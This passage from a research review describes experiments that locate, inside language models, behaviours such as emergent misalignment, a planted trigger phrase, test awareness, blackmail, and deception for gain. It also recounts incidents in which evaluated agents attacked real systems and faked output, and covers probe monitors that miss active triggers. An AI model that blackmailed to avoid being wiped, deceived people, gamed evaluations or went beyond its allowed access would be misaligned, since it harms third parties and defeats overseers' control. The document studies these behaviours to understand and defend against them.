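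The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction by comparing average activations on misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then patched heads from the fine-tuned model into the original model one at a time and measured how far each head moved the residual stream at layer 23 toward that direction.

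They ranked 368 heads this way, and three appeared in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random, we would expect 0.0009 heads in all three lists. But some overlap is unsurprising, because the models had the same starting weights and the researchers derived all three directions from the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written.

To test whether these heads cause misaligned answers, the researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model on the same text. The last section proposed a similar test for behaviors that arise in fine-tuning. The table shows the share of answers that another AI model judged coherent but misaligned.

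| Fine-tuned on | Nothing replaced | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and the figures are averages over ten such sets. The selected heads did better than every random set, and the answers did not become less coherent.

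Substantial misalignment remained, especially in the medical model, which kept 59% of its original rate. The heads' share of the total effect also looks smaller on graded measures. The next table compares three estimates of the top five heads' share of the change from fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | Movement along the direction | Preference for misaligned answers | Misaligned answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
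| Medical advice | 22% | 23% | 41% |
| Financial advice | 48% | 50% | 75% |
| Extreme sports | 52% | 38% | 73% |

The first column comes from patching the five heads into the original model, and the second from setting them to zero in the fine-tuned model. Both use ten validation prompts. The third column follows from the previous table.

A likely reason for the difference is that the judge's verdict was binary. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30, so a change from 25 to 35 would have counted as a complete repair. On the graded measures, the five heads account for about a fifth to a half of the change. The rest may come from MLP layers, which fine-tuning also changed, or from heads outside the top five. The search covered only attention heads before layer 23.

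The sample was also small, with nine test prompts and 16 answers to each, and answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. For the medical model, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage over random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points.

The three shared heads seem to function similarly in each model. Copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. However, these heads may only pass on a signal that earlier layers produce.

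The intervention seems fairly selective, though the tests for side effects were light. Replacing the same heads in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice barely changed its preferences, and scores on 30 simple math questions changed by at most one. All the models had 3 billion parameters and started from the same weights, so it remains open whether larger models, or those with different training, would depend on equally few heads.

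### A planted language switch

Researchers studying refusal or misalignment don't know in advance what the mechanism looks like or exactly what triggers it, whereas a behavior that developers plant has a known trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers trained it to switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. The switch is harmless, and researchers can measure it easily by comparing the average logit of common French tokens with that of common English ones.

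In the corrupted run, the researchers replaced the nine tokens of the trigger phrase with random noise, then restored clean activations one site at a time. Attention heads between layers 3 and 7 gather information about the phrase at the last token. No head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important together accounted for 20–25%. A researcher using a cutoff of 5% per head would have identified no heads, even though the trigger works 99% of the time.

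Restoring the last layer's MLP output, by contrast, recovered about 62% of the effect. This MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words. It seems to do the same for natural French, so removing it would probably damage that too.

The effect is also concentrated at one token position. Corrupting the residual stream at the last token of an otherwise clean run eliminated the switch to French, whichever layer the researchers chose. This is partly due to the architecture, since corrupting that position after the final layer would remove any behavior. The results for middle layers are more informative, because later heads could have read the phrase again from the earlier tokens.

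Corrupting the last position can also make the model produce nonsense, so although the switch depends on a single position, the experiment doesn't change the switch selectively.

Some of the figures depended on the corruption method. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the last token's stream at layer 3, they recovered 1% of the effect if they had corrupted the phrase with random noise, but 47% if they had replaced it with common English words. They attribute the difference to the noise disrupting the trigger positions so badly that later heads can't use the restored information. From layer 7 onward, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

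Patching also revealed a signal that a common monitoring method missed. The researchers trained linear classifiers to distinguish French from English text using the activations. In many middle and late layers, the classifiers labeled the triggered text as English, even though corrupting the last token in those layers removed the switch. A monitor that looks for signs of the final behavior may therefore miss a trigger that is already active. The study covers one trigger in one model, and a harmful trigger added during fine-tuning could work differently.

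### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested and changed its behavior, but it was unclear whether the loss of awareness caused the change. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate awareness from refusal in QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

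They collected reasoning in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested. They ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between those sentences and the rest of the same text. Then they fixed the top 5,000 neurons at their average activity outside those sentences, from the start of the prompt to the end of the answer. They did the same in three versions of another 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3.

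The intervention reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect, and scores on general benchmarks did not change. The 5,000 neurons are about 0.3% of the model's MLP neurons, so the cause is a small fraction of the network. But it is a much larger set than five heads, and the experiment doesn't show how much any one neuron contributes.

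In QwQ-32B, the intervention also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusals fell even in responses that would not have mentioned a test, and written remarks about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. The drop therefore does not show that the model refuses more when it believes it is being tested.

Feng and colleagues found that many of the selected neurons also write along refusal directions. They repeated the intervention while keeping the MLP output along the refusal direction unchanged. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals returned, so that share of the drop came from neurons that serve both functions. A researcher who measured only test mentions and refusals would have overestimated how much awareness affects refusal.

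Preventing a model from mentioning a test may not prevent it from recognizing one. To check this, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish test-like text from text typical of ordinary use. Holding the selected neurons fixed lowered the probe's score even on prompts, before the model had written anything. The score fell by 1.98 with 30,000 selected neurons fixed, but it also fell by 1.07 with 30,000 random neurons fixed. More than half of the 1.98 decrease could therefore be a general effect of disturbing so many neurons.

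Other studies also find that recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it are partly separate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that a probe could distinguish tests from ordinary use, but that this didn't predict whether a model would mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) compared measures of awareness across 37 open models and found that only one of the 15 correlations between measures was significant. It also reports that steering several layers together changed results on three tasks, while random vectors did not. If the measures reflect different mechanisms, patching one mechanism may leave the others intact.

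To study a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, researchers need to know when it occurs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) proposes training a model to print a section sign (§) whenever it recognizes a test, but never to mention the test in words. Researchers could then use the sign as a label in patching experiments, though a model trained to print it might represent awareness differently from one that learned to recognize tests on its own.

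## Agents and long reasoning traces

The behaviors in the last section appear in a single reply. An agent, by contrast, is a language model that acts repeatedly. It reads a web page or a program's output, chooses an action, and sees the result before choosing again. Many models also write long reasoning before they act, so a harmful outcome can depend on hundreds of earlier choices.

Matched pairs of runs are hard to find for agents. If an agent clicks one link in the clean run and another in the corrupted run, it sees different pages, and the two runs have little in common from then on. The context also grows after every action, so a patching site that mattered at step 2 may not matter at step 7. And because agents usually receive a record of their past actions, the same information can appear in several places in the prompt.

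Researchers can still patch a single step. Each token comes from one pass through the network over a fixed text, so a researcher who has saved the text can replay that pass and change one activation. It is harder to show that a site found at one step explains the whole episode.

### A web agent that invents page elements

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent that uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, up to three previous steps, a list of available actions and an instruction to choose from that list. In 300 episodes the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% were hallucinated, meaning they weren't on the list. On a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't include.

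The researchers first tested single components at the point where the agent starts to name a page element. They multiplied one MLP layer's output by ten, or added random noise to one attention head, and checked whether this turned valid actions into hallucinated ones. Most components had little effect. Amplifying certain MLP layers produced invalid actions, but these were often malformed or unrelated strings, unlike the agent's usual hallucinations, such as "Search make, model, or keyword".

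They then scaled groups of components together, in about 40 combinations. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones.

Steering worked much better. Aghzal and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish hallucinated from valid actions, then added the probe's direction to the residual stream at layer 17, just before the agent names the element. They also tested the same direction after changing the action list from JSON to a numbered list. The last column of the table applies each result to 1,000 actions in the agent's original mix of 326 hallucinated and 674 valid.

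| Intervention | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Hallucinated actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 326 |
| Best scaling of components | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| Steering, original format | 85.4% | 7.0% | 95 |
| Steering, numbered list | 58.1% | 7.0% | 184 |

About half of the 95 hallucinated actions that remain after steering would be new ones caused by the steering. An action also counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, whether or not it helps with the task. The 85.4% is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and the reported percentages imply that the test included only 41 hallucinated actions. Doubling the steering strength fixed none of the hallucinated actions and broke 97% of the valid ones.

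The direction fixed far fewer errors in the new format, so it depends partly on how the prompt lists the actions. Anyone using it as a safeguard would have to retest it after each change to the agent's prompt. Even in the new format, it fixed more than six times as large a share of errors as the best scaling of components did in the original format.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is distributed across components. Their results resemble the earlier example of a hundred heads that write along one direction. But scaling is a poor test of whether a small set of heads is responsible, because tripling the output of a head that wrote the wrong element makes the error worse. Copying in the head's activation from a valid step would be a fairer test.

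A probe at the last token of the prompt also predicted hallucinations before the agent had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80. The researchers infer that the agent has already committed to an invalid action. The probe may instead detect pages with no obvious next step, where hallucination is likely but not yet settled. Steering at that token fixed at most 41.5% of errors and broke 10.8% of valid actions, which fits either explanation.

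### The same information in two places

Aghzal and colleagues corrupted one part of the prompt at a time with random noise to find out which part matters. In steps where the agent had invented a "Search" element, corrupting the action list lowered the probability of that word from about 0.69 to 0.33, while corrupting the task description hardly changed it. Restoring the residual stream in the last layer recovered the lost probability, as it must so close to the output, but restoring any one attention or MLP output recovered less than 0.08.

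The same corruption often had no effect on valid actions. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element in an earlier step, so the element's name appeared in both the action list and the record of past actions. When the researchers corrupted the list in these steps, the agent recovered the name from the record.

This is redundancy across token positions, so a researcher would have to corrupt both copies to remove the name, and could then restore one to test its effect alone. The agent may read both copies in an ordinary run (overdetermination), or read the record only when the list is unreadable (preemption). To help distinguish the two, a researcher could freeze what the heads read from the record at its clean value, then corrupt the list. If the agent still names the right element, it was already getting the name from the record.

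The prompt can be redundant without the network being redundant, because the same few heads could copy the name from either the list or the record. The choice would then be localizable to those heads, even though no single position controls it. The redundancy also changes during an episode. At the first step there is no record, so corrupting the list should change the choice, but it may no longer do so one step later. How often this happens probably depends on the agent, since one that repeats itself less would leave fewer copies of the name.

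Aghzal and colleagues also tried to build matched pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list and running the step again. The agent hallucinated in only 38% of these reruns. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The researchers conclude that activation patching can't meaningfully compare such runs.

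That is true of the later steps, but at the first step the 38% of reruns that produced a hallucination give usable pairs, because the two prompts differ in a single list entry. Replacing that entry with a dummy of the same length would keep the token positions aligned. Researchers could do the same at any later step by editing the saved prompt instead of letting the two runs diverge.

### Sentences that come back

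Researchers can intervene on the text of a long reasoning trace as well as on the activations. In a method called resampling, they cut the reasoning off after a chosen sentence, let the model write the rest many times, and count the outcomes. The text up to the cut determines everything the model does next, apart from the random choice of tokens, so resampling resembles replacing the model's whole internal state. It can show where in the text an outcome becomes likely, but it can't identify which components are responsible.

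In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company will wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail. They then removed one sentence at a time and resampled the rest of the trace 100 times.

The removed idea often came back a few sentences later, so removing it once may have little effect even if the idea matters, as with backup heads. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea each time it reappeared and counted the rounds needed to eliminate it.

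Statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival comes before other ethical considerations, disappeared after about one to four rounds of removal, and their absence hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. When sentences were removed only once, every type had seemed about equally important.

The result for plans is less surprising than it looks, because a model that is about to blackmail someone almost has to write down what it will do. Removing every mention of the plan therefore comes close to removing the decision itself. The null result for self-preservation is more informative, because it suggests that the models' stated motive didn't drive their behavior. But it concerns only what the models wrote, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have a self-preservation goal without mentioning it.

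They also tested whether inserting a sentence, such as one that expresses doubt, would discourage blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces had almost no effect. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A null result from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the idea doesn't matter, because text that doesn't fit the model's reasoning may have little effect whatever idea it expresses.

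A cause can also be spread thinly over a whole trace. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favors answer B. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the first few sentences of that trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue, a method they compare to activation patching.

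Transplanting more sentences made the model give the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it, so causation was diffuse across sentences. One sign of the bias was that the model wrote "Wait", which often precedes a correction, 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

### Patching at the moment of commitment

Some decisions are more abrupt. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, combined resampling with patching to study when a model commits itself to deceiving someone. They built five environments where deception pays but no prompt asks for it:

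- a card game called Bluff, in which players can lie about the cards they put down
- a maze whose guide earns more if the route is longer
- investment advice from an adviser who earns commission
- a used-car sale in which the seller knows about hidden defects
- a salary negotiation in which the candidate can invent a better offer

Because the researchers know the true cards, routes and defects, a program can label each outcome as honest or deceptive.

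One study cut each reasoning trace at about 15 points, sampled 50 continuations from each point, and measured how many ended in deception. It called a sentence a commitment juncture if it raised this rate by more than 30 percentage points. On average, the first juncture came between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a juncture | Heads in the patched set |
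|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 32 (4.1%) |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 8 (0.8%) |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 64 (3.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 128 (8.3%) |

In three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no juncture. Some of these models may have been likely to deceive from the start. In others, the deception rate may have risen gradually. For example, ten sentences that each add 5 percentage points can take it from 30% to 80% without a juncture.

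A juncture, where one exists, provides the matched pair that agents otherwise lack. Merrill and Srivastava kept the reasoning up to the juncture and compared two next sentences the model had written from there, one deceptive and one honest. They ranked attention heads with a gradient estimate and copied the highest-ranked heads' activations from the honest sentence into the deceptive one. Using only Bluff, they chose the smallest set of heads whose patching at least halved the deceptive sentence's average probability per token.

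These sets lowered that probability by 45.5% to 75.4% in new games of Bluff, depending on the model, and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other four environments. Random sets of the same size mostly lowered it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also had less effect than those from the matched honest sentence.

The transfer to new environments is good evidence that the heads do something general, but what they do may not be specific to deception. Activations from a different sentence carry information about different words, which could make the original wording less likely whether or not it was deceptive. A closer control would copy activations from a second deceptive sentence written from the same beginning. A model could also express the same lie in other words, so a less probable sentence doesn't imply less deception.

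Merrill and Srivastava tested behavior more directly in Qwen-7B. They steered the model for the first 50 tokens after the cut, using a direction computed from honest and deceptive activations at the selected heads. The average deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9% across ten starting points in each environment. They kept the steering brief on purpose and note that the model could still commit to deception afterwards, much as removed sentences came back in the blackmail traces.

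In the maze, any move off the shortest route is labeled deceptive, even if the model made an honest mistake. Patching at junctures covers only the traces that have one, which excludes 84% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive traces.

### How investigators explained real incidents

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, explains the attack mainly from text. Three researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a board the agents used to communicate. They also interviewed nine researchers.

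The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat. The investigators could not test this by rerunning or patching the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted research access. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

The transcripts were an imperfect record. At least 7% contained output that agents had faked, although the investigators found only small, obvious tests. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so other AI agents did much of the analysis. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The blackmail experiments also suggest that a motive that appears in a model's reasoning may have little effect on what it does.

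The attack also involved redundancy between agents. One agent set up the main message board, but others had started a different board about five hours earlier. Without that agent, the others might well have organized on the earlier board, so the but-for test could miss its role. Redundancy between agents doesn't imply redundancy inside the network. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so intervening on a shared direction could have changed all of them at once.

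Anthropic could study its own incidents more closely because it still had the models. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The models had been told during the evaluations that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The company attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

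In the September assessment, researchers read the models' reasoning, asked the models questions partway through a transcript, resampled edited transcripts, and used tools that translate activations into words. None of these methods edits activations, so the causal evidence comes from the edited transcripts.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic replayed the transcript from just before the model chose this plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without these signs. It abandoned the original route completely only when Anthropic added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated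 way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

These edits changed only one part of a long transcript, and the earlier steps may have led the model to continue as before. A reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the context, and in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. An edit that has no effect late in an episode might therefore have worked earlier, when the model had fewer of its own steps to continue from.

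Resampling also showed that another transcript made an internal research model's judgment look more reliable than it was. The model had stopped attacking a company after recognizing that the company was real, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 200 actions about two thirds of the time. If the chances are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

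The tools for reading activations gave weaker evidence. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool's description of its activations suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tool can produce false descriptions. Even an accurate description would show only that the activations contained this information, not that it affected the model's actions.

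Patching could test that, and Anthropic's edited transcripts would be a good starting point. One version would contain a line stating that the host is on the public internet, and the other a line of equal length stating that the host is simulated. Everything before that line would be identical, so researchers could copy activations from one version to the other and see which sites, if any, make the model abandon the upload.
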